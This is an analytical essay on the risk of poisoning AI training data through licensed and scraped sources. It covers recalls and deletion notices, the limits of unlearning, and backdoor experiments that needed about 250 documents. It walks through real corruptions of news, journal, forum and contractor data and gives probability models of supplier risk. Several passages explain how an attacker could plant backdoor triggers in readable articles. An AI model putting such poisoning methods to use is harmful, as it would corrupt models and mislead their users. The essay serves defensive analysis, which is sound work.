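A document is easy to withdraw until training starts. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the differences between the Realtime streaming event types* describes a live stream with separate notices for changed pages, deleted pages and material that editors have hidden. A developer can apply these notices to its own copy automatically. They are only useful if somebody acts on them, though, and the terms let customers keep the data indefinitely.

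Reddit goes further and requires its partners to respect deletions. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, the rule covers posts that users delete and posts that Reddit removes for breaking its content policy. Reddit wrote the rule to protect privacy, but the same process should also withdraw spam and planted posts that Reddit takes down. It is less clear whether the rule covers posts removed by the volunteer moderators of individual forums, who do much of the daily work. Saltman adds that Reddit notifies licensees of deletions "in real-time" and can cut off a partner that it believes is ignoring them.

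A supplier with several customers should extend a recall to all of them. In Sheh and Geappen's comparison with food, a supplier that learns of a contaminated ingredient warns the other manufacturers that received the same batch. If one AI company found altered stories in a news agency's archive, the agency could warn its other customers too. The agency would need to know which customers had received which versions, and each developer would need to know which of its models had been trained on those versions.

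Deleting a document does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Pixel Envy points out that companies will not redo their models every time someone deletes a post. The deletion keeps the post out of the next model, which may be months away, while people go on using the current one.

Developers can try to make a model forget unwanted material through further training that pushes it away from that material. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested how thoroughly this works in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They used several methods to remove a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of those facts and asked it about the others, which it could not have guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy, so most of the information was apparently still there and had only become harder to reach.

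Backdoors may be easier to weaken, as they were in Souly and colleagues' experiments, if the developer knows which behaviour to correct. A good record of the data would help, because a developer that knows which documents an intruder altered can read them, work out the trigger and train against it. Without the record, the developer may not know that there is a backdoor.

The surest remedy is to train again without the bad documents, and both Graf and colleagues and Penningtons Law warn that this may be necessary. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 30 billion parameters and a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, that is

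6 × (3 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 750,000 hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $2 an hour. A leading commercial model may need hundreds of times as much computation. The developer would also have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

The cost of retraining depends on when the bad text entered the training data. If it arrived in a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, like Olmo 3's, the developer could return to a copy of the model saved just before that stage. Repeating the stage would cost about a sixtieth as much, or $25,000 in this example, plus the cost of the later training. Removing bad fine-tuning data would usually cost even less. Developers that keep licensed archives for midtraining can recall them relatively cheaply, although each document also makes up a larger share of the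 training data in that stage.

### What a careful scraper could do

A developer can get many of the benefits of a feed without signing anything, because they depend on how it collects and stores text.

| Benefit of a feed | What a scraper could do instead | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No readers' comments | Delete comment sections before extracting the text | Unusual page layouts will defeat the software |
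| No expired domains | Save pages on the first visit and recheck a site when its owner changes | A new owner may be hard to detect |
| Fixed versions | Hash the saved copy | There is no publisher's original to compare it with |
| Corrections and withdrawals | Revisit pages and compare versions | A missing page could be a withdrawal or a broken link |
| Fewer decoys | Crawl only approved sites and obey their instructions | A site can still send crawlers different text |

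The list of approved sites probably gives the most protection. An attacker could no longer get text into the training set by setting up a new website, and if the developer also removed comments, the attacker would have to alter something that the approved sites had published themselves. Together, these measures would give almost as much protection as a licence with the same sites. This depends on approving only sites whose owners control what appears on them, because approving all of Reddit would let in text from anyone with an account.

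Comparing successive crawls also helps against brief attacks. If a sentence appears in one crawl but not the next, the developer can leave it out, much as it would a reverted Wikipedia edit. This takes time and storage, and it fails if the false text stays up.

A developer that downloads Wikipedia's ordinary snapshots could look up some of the scores separately. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator describes a planned public connection to the revert-risk model, and HexDocs' *Wiki.LiftWing* documents a free program for querying Wikimedia's scoring models. But looking up scores for millions of articles would be slow, and a free Wikimedia Enterprise account already supplies the scores along with the text.

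If an intruder changed last month's articles on a newspaper's site, the newspaper may not know that a scraper has copied them, so the scraper cannot count on a warning. The scraper also has no right to inspect the publisher's access logs. It cannot reach private archives, and some public ones are closing to crawlers. Reddit has sued Anthropic and Perplexity over alleged scraping. In August 2025 it stopped the Internet Archive from crawling anything beyond Reddit's homepage, saying that AI companies were taking posts from the archive to avoid paying for them.

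## How licensed and contracted sources have been corrupted

A licence gives a developer whatever is in the supplier's system, so its value for security depends on how often bad material gets into such systems and how long it stays there. News agencies, journals, picture libraries, forums and contractor firms have all had public failures. Most of the people who introduced the bad material wanted money, academic credit or political attention and probably never thought about AI training, but someone trying to corrupt training data could have used many of the same methods.

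### Intruders at news agencies and newspapers

At 2 p.m. on 31 May 2024, intruders published a false dispatch through the Polish Press Agency (PAP), Poland's national news agency, announcing that 200,000 people would be called up and sent to Ukraine. The Associated Press' *Poland says a fake news report on mobilizing 200,000 men* reports that PAP withdrew it eight minutes later. The intruders published it again at 2.20 p.m., according to Notes from Poland (2024), and PAP withdrew it again. That evening, PAP's managers said they had found and blocked the flaw that let the intruders in, Polskie Radio reported. Polish officials blamed Russia, and PAP later reported that prosecutors had opened a criminal inquiry.

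Accounts differ on whether the dispatch appeared only on PAP's website or also went out on the wire to subscribers. If it did go out on the wire, an AI company with a live feed would have received a false call-up notice and, minutes later, its withdrawal. A search assistant could have repeated the notice to users before the withdrawal arrived, while a developer collecting text for training would have had weeks to apply it. A scraper would be more likely to pick up the press coverage, some of which reprinted the false sentences to debunk them.

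PAP's staff caught the dispatch quickly because it falsely announced a mobilisation. An attacker trying to influence a model would do better to alter an old article that nobody was reading.

The intruders in a campaign called Ghostwriter came closer to doing that. *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign* (Foster, Riddell and colleagues, 2020) traces the campaign back to at least March 2017. It aimed to turn readers in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland against NATO. LRT (2020), Lithuania's public broadcaster, reports that the intruders got into news sites' publishing systems and replaced content with invented articles. One article, on a local Lithuanian site in September 2019, accused German soldiers of desecrating a Jewish cemetery.

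Mandiant's *Ghostwriter update*, from the security company that named the campaign, lists 34 operations between 2016 and March 2021. Twenty involved hacked websites, though some belonged to governments or politicians. In one operation from October 2020, someone took text from a genuine report on a NATO meeting, retitled it and inserted passages about a coming war with Russia. The altered article appeared on at least two Polish news sites and a county's official website. Because most of such an article is real journalism, a filter based on style would be unlikely to reject it. Mandiant could not confirm that these sites were hacked on that occasion, but one of them, Prawy.pl, had been hacked before.

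In February 2021 the campaign used several hijacked sources to support one story. Posts from a Polish official's Twitter account accused a female officer of providing escort services to politicians. A false statement on the website of the speaker of the lower house responded to those posts, and a false article on the website of the weekly magazine Tygodnik Solidarność reported both. A developer who cross-checked the story would have found three sources that agreed. The magazine later published an article explaining that hackers had used its site.

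Mandiant does not say how long most of these articles stayed up. The hacked outlets were mostly small, and small outlets rarely have AI licences. But if one had supplied a developer with a feed from the same publishing system, the feed would have included the false articles.

### Paid placement through newswires

An attacker can get text onto news sites without breaking into them, because many sites automatically republish press releases that newswires such as GlobeNewswire distribute for a fee. In September 2021 someone used a fraudulent GlobeNewswire account to announce that Walmart would accept litecoin, a cryptocurrency. Reuters and other news organisations reported the announcement before Walmart denied it, and GlobeNewswire told readers the same day to disregard the release.

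Propaganda can remain online much longer because no company has an urgent reason to deny it. In July 2023 Mandiant described HaiEnergy, a pro-Chinese campaign that had used newswire services to place articles on web addresses belonging to at least 32 American news outlets. The outlets' own reporters had nothing to do with the articles. DFRLab's test of Llama showed that models can learn this sort of material.

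A licence may help keep sponsored pages out of the training data. A scraper set to accept a newspaper's whole domain will copy those pages along with the journalism, whereas a publisher can leave them out of a feed of its own articles. The developer would still need to ask whether the publisher does so.

### Articles that editors bought

Newspapers also license text from other companies, and they do not always check it. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, only five of which existed, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The authors were real, but a chatbot had invented the other ten titles. A freelancer had compiled the supplement for King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with comics and columns.

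The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that the freelancer did the work in February. The Inquirer printed the supplement on 15 May, the Sun-Times printed it that Sunday, and readers were mocking the list online by 20 May. Neither newsroom had edited it. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, an executive at the company that owns the Sun-Times said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement and that the paper had not usually reviewed inserts it bought.

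Bauder (2025) notes in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that King Features had a strict rule against using AI, but the freelancer did not disclose using a chatbot. It was not clear who at King Features was responsible for editing the supplement. The newspapers were in the same position as an AI developer that licenses its data. Their supplier was reputable and had a rule against using AI, but they still published a reading list that included nonexistent books.

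King Features told the Inquirer that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement, while Bauder reports only two. Neither Hearst nor OpenAI has said whether their licensing agreement covers King Features. The supplement also appeared in the papers' digital replicas of the printed page, which Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* calls the "e-paper". Crawlers often cannot reach such editions, so a customer licensing a complete print archive could have received pages that a scraper missed. Both papers later deleted the supplement from their digital editions.

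A more elaborate fraud came from a supposed freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) found Blanchard's work at six publications. Most of the articles named and quoted people who could not be traced. The table also draws on Tobitt's follow-up report. The last column of the table shows which publications' owners had already announced agreements with OpenAI.

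| Outlet | Time online in 2025 | Owner's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wired | About two weeks from May | Condé Nast, with OpenAI |
| Business Insider (two essays) | April to 19 August | Axel Springer, with OpenAI |
| SFGate | April to late August | Hearst, with OpenAI |
| Naked Politics | May to late August | None reported |
| Index on Censorship | Latest issue until August | None reported |
| Cone Magazine | Until 19 August | None reported |

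Business Insider's essays are the clearest example of invented text in a catalogue licensed for training. When Axel Springer announced its deal with OpenAI in December 2023, it named Business Insider and said that OpenAI would use the group's content for training. The Condé Nast and Hearst announcements described showing articles in ChatGPT. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI collected the essays during their four months online and trained on them.

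Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that Wired found the problem when the writer could not supply the details its payment system needed and asked for PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. Wired admitted that the piece had skipped the usual fact-check and senior edit. The other outlets learned about Blanchard after Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, received a pitch for a story about a Colorado mining town that did not exist and alerted Press Gazette. Business Insider removed its essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette asked about them.

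By then Mashable and Fast Company had written about the couples in the Wired article. Those stories would remain after the original was deleted, so a developer could receive the same fabrication from publishers that had never dealt with Blanchard.

Business Insider then checked its other contributors. In a memo published by Roush (2025) in *Business Insider EIC*, the editor-in-chief said the site had removed more essays over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* counted at least 34 deleted articles under 13 bylines. That is far fewer than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their experiments, and an editor would surely have rejected the strings of random words in those documents. But a patient attacker could write readable essays that share an unusual phrase, and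 some publications would pay for them.

Press Gazette had also exposed "experts" who answered journalists' requests for comment with AI-written text. In return they got publicity or a web link for a company, and some may have used false names. Even a single quotation puts an outsider's words into an article under a trusted reporter's name.

### How much AI-written text newspapers contain

These frauds show that newspapers can fail, but how often they fail matters more when comparing them with the web. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check 186,507 online articles that 1,528 newspapers published from June to September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's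 maker, but an outside test found that the detector wrongly flagged only 0.08 per cent of human text.

Projecting Visokay and colleagues' August 2026 estimate back at their measured growth rate suggests that about 15 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated text in summer 2025. Russell and colleagues' figure for newspaper articles was 9.1 per cent. The gap for new text must be wider, because the newspaper articles were all new and the web figure includes pages from before chatbots. Russell and colleagues also used a different method, counting flagged articles without correcting for the detector's errors.

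Pangram flagged AI text in 1.7 per cent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. The rate was under 1 per cent at papers owned by Hearst and over 15 per cent at those owned by Boone Newsmedia. It was 31 per cent for articles in languages other than English, which came mostly from Spanish-language outlets in the United States, and 8 per cent for articles in English. On the web, by contrast, English pages are more likely to contain AI text.

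Russell and colleagues collected the news articles through the newspapers' public feeds. A scraper that chose the same large newspapers would therefore get the same low rate of AI text without a licence. A collective licence covering thousands of small publishers might bring in much more AI text than scraping a few national newspapers.

Even the largest newspapers publish outside contributors on their opinion pages. In summer 2025, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7 per cent of their other articles. Most of the writers flagged were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives. The researchers obtained the opinion articles from ProQuest, a commercial newspaper database, so its paying customers receive the flagged articles too.

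AI-written articles are also less reliable. The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, fully AI-written articles with such errors would make up about 2.1 per cent of it (0.052 × 0.41) and human-written ones about 4.5 per cent (0.909 × 0.05), so leaving out AI text would remove only a minority of the articles with errors. The 4.5 per cent estimate is based on only five articles with errors, so it could easily be off by half.

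Academic journals have a less clear advantage over the web. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", that had suddenly become common in biomedical abstracts, and estimated that chatbots had helped write at least 13.5 per cent of those published in 2024. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that between about 6 and 11 per cent of web pages contained AI text that year. This again compares new writing with pages of all ages. It also does not measure accuracy, since many scientists use a chatbot to correct their English.

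### Thousands of bad papers at Hindawi

Fabricated research is a bigger problem than polished English, and in the worst known case, large numbers of fake papers passed peer review. Wiley bought the open-access journal publisher Hindawi in 2021. Soon afterwards, "paper mills", businesses that sell fake papers or authorship to researchers, flooded Hindawi's special issues. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that this cost Wiley an estimated $35 million to $40 million in revenue in one financial year.

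Gao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals*, counted 11,371 papers retracted in batches between November 2022 and March 2024. Almost all came from 468 special issues, where guest editors rather than the journals' usual staff decided what to accept. The journals took an average of 46 days to accept a paper and retracted it an average of 526 days after publication. For 1,666 papers, retraction took more than two years.

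One guest editor had handled 417 of the retracted papers, and six others more than 200 each. Gao and colleagues warn against assuming that the editors were guilty, since in at least one case someone had stolen a doctoral student's identity. That is just as worrying for a developer, because a single guest editor's account had passed more than the 250 documents that a simple backdoor requires. Wiley listed "incoherent or incomprehensible content" among the faults in its retraction notices.

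Outsiders spotted some of the papers before Wiley acted. In one case, people on social media ridiculed a figure, and the journal retracted that paper alone. The journal took months more to retract dozens of others from the same special issue. A developer who learned of the first retraction would have had good reason to distrust the whole issue, but the publisher did not warn about the whole issue in its notice.

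Developers did not need to buy these papers, because Hindawi gave away its whole output as a collection for data mining. Scraping and licensing would therefore have delivered the same text. Anyone who downloaded the collection at the end of 2022 would have received most of the bad papers and hardly any of the retractions. Later downloads included the retraction notices, but as separate documents. To match them to papers, Gao and colleagues had to fetch the notices again from Hindawi's website. A developer that did not do the same would have trained on both the fake papers and the notices. Wiley sells training rights to AI companies, though it described the content in its first large deal, worth $23 million, as books.

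Moving to another publisher's journals, or even to Wiley's older ones, would reduce the problem but not remove it. Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* describes retractions over compromised peer review at Wiley journals that had never belonged to Hindawi. Fake papers can also influence genuine ones. Gao and colleagues counted 26,649 citations of the retracted papers, although four in ten of those papers had none.

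### AI pictures in Adobe's licensed set

Adobe promoted its image generator, Firefly, as a safer choice for businesses because it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, a library of pictures that contributors license to the company. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 per cent of the training pictures came from AI generators, including Midjourney, a competitor accused of training on artists' work without permission. Contributors had uploaded these pictures to Adobe Stock, which allowed AI-generated work if they labelled it.

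Adobe knew that its library included such pictures and kept some for training, and Bloomberg reported that employees had disagreed about this. Adobe replied that its moderators checked every submission for trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. Those checks deal with copyright and would not necessarily find an ordinary-looking picture with a misleading caption.

The pictures also brought traces of scraped data into a licensed corpus, because Midjourney had trained its model on pictures from the web. AI pictures made up five per cent of Adobe's corpus, which is 20,000 times the share of swapped pictures in Carlini and colleagues' attack on an image model. Adobe's AI pictures were not an attack, but they show how much outside material a contributor-run library can take in. Getty Images, by contrast, had banned AI pictures in September 2022.

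### Planted posts on Reddit

Reddit sells access to posts from anyone with an account, so an attacker can plant text there without a break-in or an editor's approval. Google and OpenAI signed agreements with Reddit in 2024. Later that year, researchers at the University of Zurich began an experiment on persuasion in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. Over about four months, and without telling readers about the experiment, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, some in the voice of an invented rape survivor or trauma counsellor.

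The researchers themselves disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the public in April. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts during the experiment, but it evidently missed some. Its customers could have received the surviving comments for months with no sign that the experiences in them were made up. Reddit banned the accounts and condemned the experiment.

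Other people corrupt sources openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit forum created in January 2026 that had 46,000 followers by August. (A Reddit spokesperson quoted in the article calls it r/poisonai.) Its members write false stories, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. In June they briefly got DuckDuckGo's search assistant to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One of the posts behind this claimed that JD Vance had died at the age of 205 and that Trump had caught the disease from him.

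The assistant almost certainly found the posts by searching, as chatbots did with the invented hot-dog ranking, although AdNews presents the incident as poisoned training. The forum's effect on training data is unknown.

Reddit left the forum alone because it considered the posts obvious satire. That is reasonable for human readers, but because Reddit didn't delete the posts, its rule requiring customers to respect deletions doesn't protect them here. A developer can easily exclude r/poison by name, but would have more trouble excluding the same members' posts in forums about cookery or plumbing.

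Advertisers have a stronger motive than pranksters to post where nobody will suspect them. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes ReplyGuy, a service that uses AI to slip product recommendations into Reddit conversations. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 404 Media reports that the volunteer moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone treatments because companies that sell them had been posting there to influence chatbots' answers. The ban also blocked honest posts on those subjects.

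One added sentence can be enough to change what a chatbot recommends when it searches Reddit. In a study covered by 404 Media, researchers added a sentence recommending a restaurant to a comment from an Austin food forum, and the model then recommended the restaurant and cited the comment. They tested this on stored copies to avoid misleading real users. The study did not test whether such edits affect models trained on Reddit data.

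Reddit told AdNews that its systems block 23 million views of spam a day and had recently caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Neither figure measures how much gets through. No published study compares the rate of planted comments on Reddit with that on similar forums without licences, and there is little reason to expect Reddit's to be lower. A licence might raise it, because advertisers now know that AI companies pay for what people write there.

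### Spam and chatbot answers from contractors

Contracted workers can put text straight into fine-tuning data, where a few dozen poisoned examples may be enough to corrupt a model. In June 2025 the magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale AI documents about spam in the company's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to the documents, some workers submitted nonsense, wrong answers or text from chatbots, and Scale had trouble keeping them out. Scale replied that its safeguards had removed the spam before anything went to customers. Outsiders cannot check this, because neither company has published the data that Google received.

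Workers who paste in chatbot answers usually want to finish faster. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the summaries and keystroke records that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. According to Visokay and colleagues' figures, roughly 4 per cent of web pages at that time were AI text. On this task, paying people to write produced a far higher share of AI text than scraping would have.

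The comparison is limited because chatbots summarise well, the sample was small, and the doctors and lawyers whom newer vendors hire may behave differently. In a later experiment, the same researchers roughly halved chatbot use by asking workers to avoid it and making it harder to copy and paste. Like the rule at King Features, a request alone leaves the buyer dependent on people's honesty, so a vendor that records how workers produce their answers has better evidence than one with only a policy.

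Scale also left some of its instructions exposed. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. An intruder could have altered the work of every contractor who followed a guide to good answers by changing one line in it, without writing any training examples. Business Insider found no sign that anyone had done this. Scale turned off public sharing and said it would investigate.

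### Stolen data and altered data

Exposed documents let outsiders learn secrets, and those that anyone could edit also let them change the work. Reports of "breaches" often leave out this difference. An intruder who can only read a vendor's files may learn how a laboratory trains its models, but cannot alter the files to poison those models.

The data vendor Mercor confirmed a breach in spring 2026. The intruders got in through LiteLLM, open-source software that had been compromised, and a hacking group claimed to have taken several terabytes of data. WIRED reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. The public accounts describe theft, with no report of anyone altering work on its way to a customer. But an attacker could later use stolen identity documents and login details to pose as a vetted specialist and tamper with the work.

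In 2015 American prosecutors charged members of a group that had broken into three press-release services, Business Wire, PR Newswire and Marketwired. Over about five years, the group copied more than 100,000 announcements before publication and traded shares on what they learned. The case suggests that an intruder at a text supplier can go unnoticed for years. It does not show how long someone could keep changing the text, because these thieves had a reason to leave it unchanged, since an altered announcement would have exposed them.

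### No public case of a model poisoned through a licence

No public report shows that anyone has poisoned a deployed model through a licensed feed. For licensed text, the closest case is the invented essays that Business Insider published, but nobody has shown that a model learned from them. Firefly did train on unwanted pictures from a licensed library, but Adobe had knowingly accepted them.

This absence is not very reassuring, because suppliers and developers are unlikely to both notice such an attack and publish what they found. Most of the failures above came to light because a person saw something wrong, such as a mobilisation nobody had ordered or a freelancer who could not fill in a payment form. Readers and accountants would not notice an unusual phrase added to a few hundred old articles, and the developer's tests would probably miss the resulting backdoor.

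A company that found an attack in its licensed data would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders cannot search private archives. The record is also short, because most of the public deals date from 2024 or later. The lack of reported attacks is as consistent with nobody having tried as it is with attacks going undetected.

Publishers could check for tampering at modest cost by comparing their current archives with old backups. For newspapers, printed copies in libraries are an even better record, because an intruder who rewrites a story in the database cannot change them.

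## Whether a few suppliers are safer than many

The known failures at newspapers, journals, forums and contractor firms are not enough to estimate how often suppliers let bad text through, so the percentages in the calculations below are guesses used to illustrate. The calculations are still useful because whether a few suppliers are safer than many depends mainly on the type of attack, and the arithmetic shows how wrong a guess would have to be to reverse the answer.

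### When one bad supplier is enough

Imagine that a developer buys all its text from n suppliers. Each has the same chance, p, of delivering poison before training starts, and they fail independently, so a failure at one makes a failure at another no more likely. In a fixed-count attack, one supplier can carry all the poison the attacker needs, since 250 documents are very few in an archive of any size. The attack fails only if every supplier stays clean, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The risk is therefore

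R = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the risk that at least one fails is 63 per cent with a hundred suppliers and 4.9 per cent with five. For the five to be as risky as the hundred, each would need a failure rate of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. Five suppliers are therefore safer than a hundred against this type of attack unless concentration makes each one about eighteen times as likely to fail.

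That could easily happen. Suppose attackers who would have spread their attempts evenly over the hundred suppliers all turn to the five instead. Each of the five then faces twenty times as many attempts. If each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, each supplier's risk rises to that same 18 per cent and the developer has gained nothing. Buying from fewer suppliers helps only if the remaining ones are harder to corrupt per attempt, or if some attackers give up.

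Limiting how much poison each supplier can carry makes a bigger difference. If someone would notice more than 50 poisoned documents at any one supplier, an attacker who needs 250 has to corrupt five suppliers. With a hundred suppliers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, this lowers the risk from 63 per cent to 0.3 per cent. With only five suppliers, all five would have to be corrupted, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. A developer cannot limit the poison directly, but it can limit how much unchecked new or recently altered text it accepts from each supplier.

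### When the attacker needs a share of the text

Now suppose that an attack works only if at least a fifth of the corpus's text on a subject is false, and that every supplier contributes equally. With five suppliers, corrupting one is enough, so the risk is again 4.9 per cent. With a hundred suppliers, at least twenty must be corrupted. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance of that is about 2 in 10^20.

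| Chance that each supplier fails | Five suppliers, either attack | 100 suppliers, fixed-count attack | 100 suppliers, share-dependent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% | 54% |
| 30% | 83% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Having many suppliers is much safer here when failures are rare, but not when they are common. At a failure rate of 30 per cent, about thirty of the hundred suppliers will be bad, and the attacker needs only twenty. Adding suppliers makes the proportion of bad ones more predictable, which helps the developer only if that proportion is usually below what the attacker needs.

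The figures for five suppliers are probably too high. To supply a fifth of the text on a subject through one newspaper, an attacker would have to falsify everything the newspaper had published on it. Readers would surely notice if the subject were a war or an election, though perhaps not if it were a minor chemical compound.

Only suppliers that cover the subject count. If a developer buys from a hundred publishers but only two reported a leak at a local chemical plant, it has two suppliers on that subject. The size of each supplier also matters. If one agency provides 30 per cent of the text on a subject and seventy small papers provide 1 per cent each, an attacker can get the necessary fifth from the agency alone, and adding more small papers barely changes that.

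### Replacing scraped text or adding to it

So far the developer has bought all its text. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead added licensed text to scraped text, which gives a fixed-count attacker two routes. If the chance of poison getting in from the web is p_web, and the chance of it getting in through any licensed supplier is p_licensed, the combined risk is

R = 1 − (1 − p_web)(1 − p_licensed) = p_web + p_licensed × (1 − p_web)

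Adding licensed text to an unchanged crawl cannot reduce the risk below p_web, because the second term is never negative. If, for illustration, the risk is 30 per cent from the web and 4.9 per cent from five licensed suppliers, the combined risk is 33 per cent. Replacing the scraped text with the licensed text would leave only the 4.9 per cent.

A deliberate attacker would also choose the cheapest route. If posting comments costs less than bribing a news agency's employee, the attacker will post comments, and the agency's excellent security will not protect the developer from them.

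A developer with a fixed amount of computing time may drop some web pages from the crawl to make room for the licensed text, which makes an attack slightly harder. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about 190,000 comments for a simple backdoor. If licensed text replaces a randomly chosen fifth of the web pages, that number rises to about 240,000, which would hardly deter anyone who has automated the posting.

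Adding honest text does more against attacks that need a certain share of the text on a subject. Suppose a corpus has 4,000 honest pages on a subject and an attack needs a fifth of all the pages on it. The attacker has to plant 1,000 false pages. If the developer adds 1,000 licensed articles on the subject, the attacker has to plant 1,250. The gain is proportional to how much the licensed suppliers have written on the subject, so it could be very large for one that the web covers badly and a trade publisher covers well.

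A developer can also replace scraped text on some subjects and keep it on others. For instance, it might take medical text only from approved journals but still scrape cookery pages. This would make it harder for an attacker to get the model to give false medical advice, but an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor could use the cookery pages.

### Weakest links

The economist Hal Varian describes a similar problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the example of a city defended by a wall. The city's safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from the combined work of all its builders, and on the weakest link if attackers can climb over the lowest point. A fixed-count attack resembles the weakest-link case. A share-dependent attack is closer to the total-effort case, because each supplier's honest text increases the amount of false text the attacker has to produce.

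Varian's results agree with the arithmetic. When some people find it harder than others to take care, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a bigger group is more likely to include somebody very careless, who decides the outcome. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable, because there the outcome depends on the most diligent person, and a bigger group is more likely to include somebody very diligent.

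One of Varian's results seems to conflict with this. He finds that the number of people in a weakest-link system makes no difference if they are all identical, whereas the calculation above gave a risk of 63 per cent for a hundred identical suppliers. In his model, failure depends only on the lowest level of effort, so a hundred equally careful builders leave a wall of even height. The risk from suppliers also depends on luck, because newspapers that take the same care can still have different luck with the freelancers they hire.

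Suppliers differ, so a developer that needs only a few can choose good ones. Suppose that half of the hundred suppliers have a failure rate of 0.2 per cent and the other half 1.8 per cent, which keeps the average at 1 per cent. If the developer picks five from the better half, the chance that at least one fails is 1 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for five suppliers at the average rate. But the developer has to know which suppliers are better, and a publisher's fame is a poor guide to how well it guards its archive.

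Varian also explains why suppliers may take too little care. Each person in the model weighs their effort against their own benefit and ignores everyone else's. A newspaper pays for its own security, while most of the harm from a poisoned model would fall on the developer and its users. Varian concludes that, for weakest-link systems, making people pay whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right amount of effort, but making them pay only if they fell below a standard of care does. In a data contract, this favours terms on access and logging over a clause about damages.

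### Bigger prizes

The usual objection to relying on a few suppliers, that they make better targets, applies mainly when an attacker needs to control a share of the text or when a supplier serves several developers. It applies less clearly to an attack on one developer that needs only a fixed number of documents. An attacker who gets 250 documents into the corpus plants the same backdoor whether the supplier is one of five or one of a hundred.

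Varian's model of attackers helps show the effect of a bigger prize. The defender values a working system at v and pays c per unit of effort. The attacker values a failure at w and pays d per unit. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it that way. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps going anyway.

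When a supplier gains customers, w rises because a break-in reaches more models. The supplier's own stake, v, also rises because it has more income to lose. If both increase fourfold, the result of the comparison doesn't change. But a licence fee reflects what the text is worth to its buyers, not how much harm a poisoned model could do, so w may well grow faster than v. Developers could partly correct this by paying for security separately.

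No published figures show whether attacks on big suppliers succeed more or less often than attacks on small ones. The news sites that intruders altered in the Ghostwriter campaign were mostly small, which suggests that small outlets are easier to break into. But a few dozen incidents in one region are not enough to show whether concentration raises the risk eighteenfold.

### One breach, several models

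Sharing suppliers changes the risk for the industry even when each developer's risk stays the same. Suppose four developers have five suppliers each, and every supplier has a 1 per cent chance of delivering poisoned data. If all twenty suppliers are different, the chance that at least one developer receives poisoned data is 18 per cent, but the chance that all four do is about one in 170,000. If the developers share the same five suppliers, the chance that at least one receives poisoned data is 4.9 per cent, but whenever one does, all four do.

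Each developer faces a 4.9 per cent risk in both cases, so no developer has a reason of its own to avoid a popular supplier. The public might prefer separate suppliers despite more frequent failures. If one model goes wrong, people can switch to another, and researchers can compare the two to find the fault. Neither works if all the leading models were trained on the same altered archive.

Kelly's conclusion in Media and the Machine that no publisher dominates is about bargaining power. A seller that can't set prices could still poison four or five companies' models at once. The four-developer example assumes that every customer trains on what it buys, but many recent deals cover use in live answers instead.

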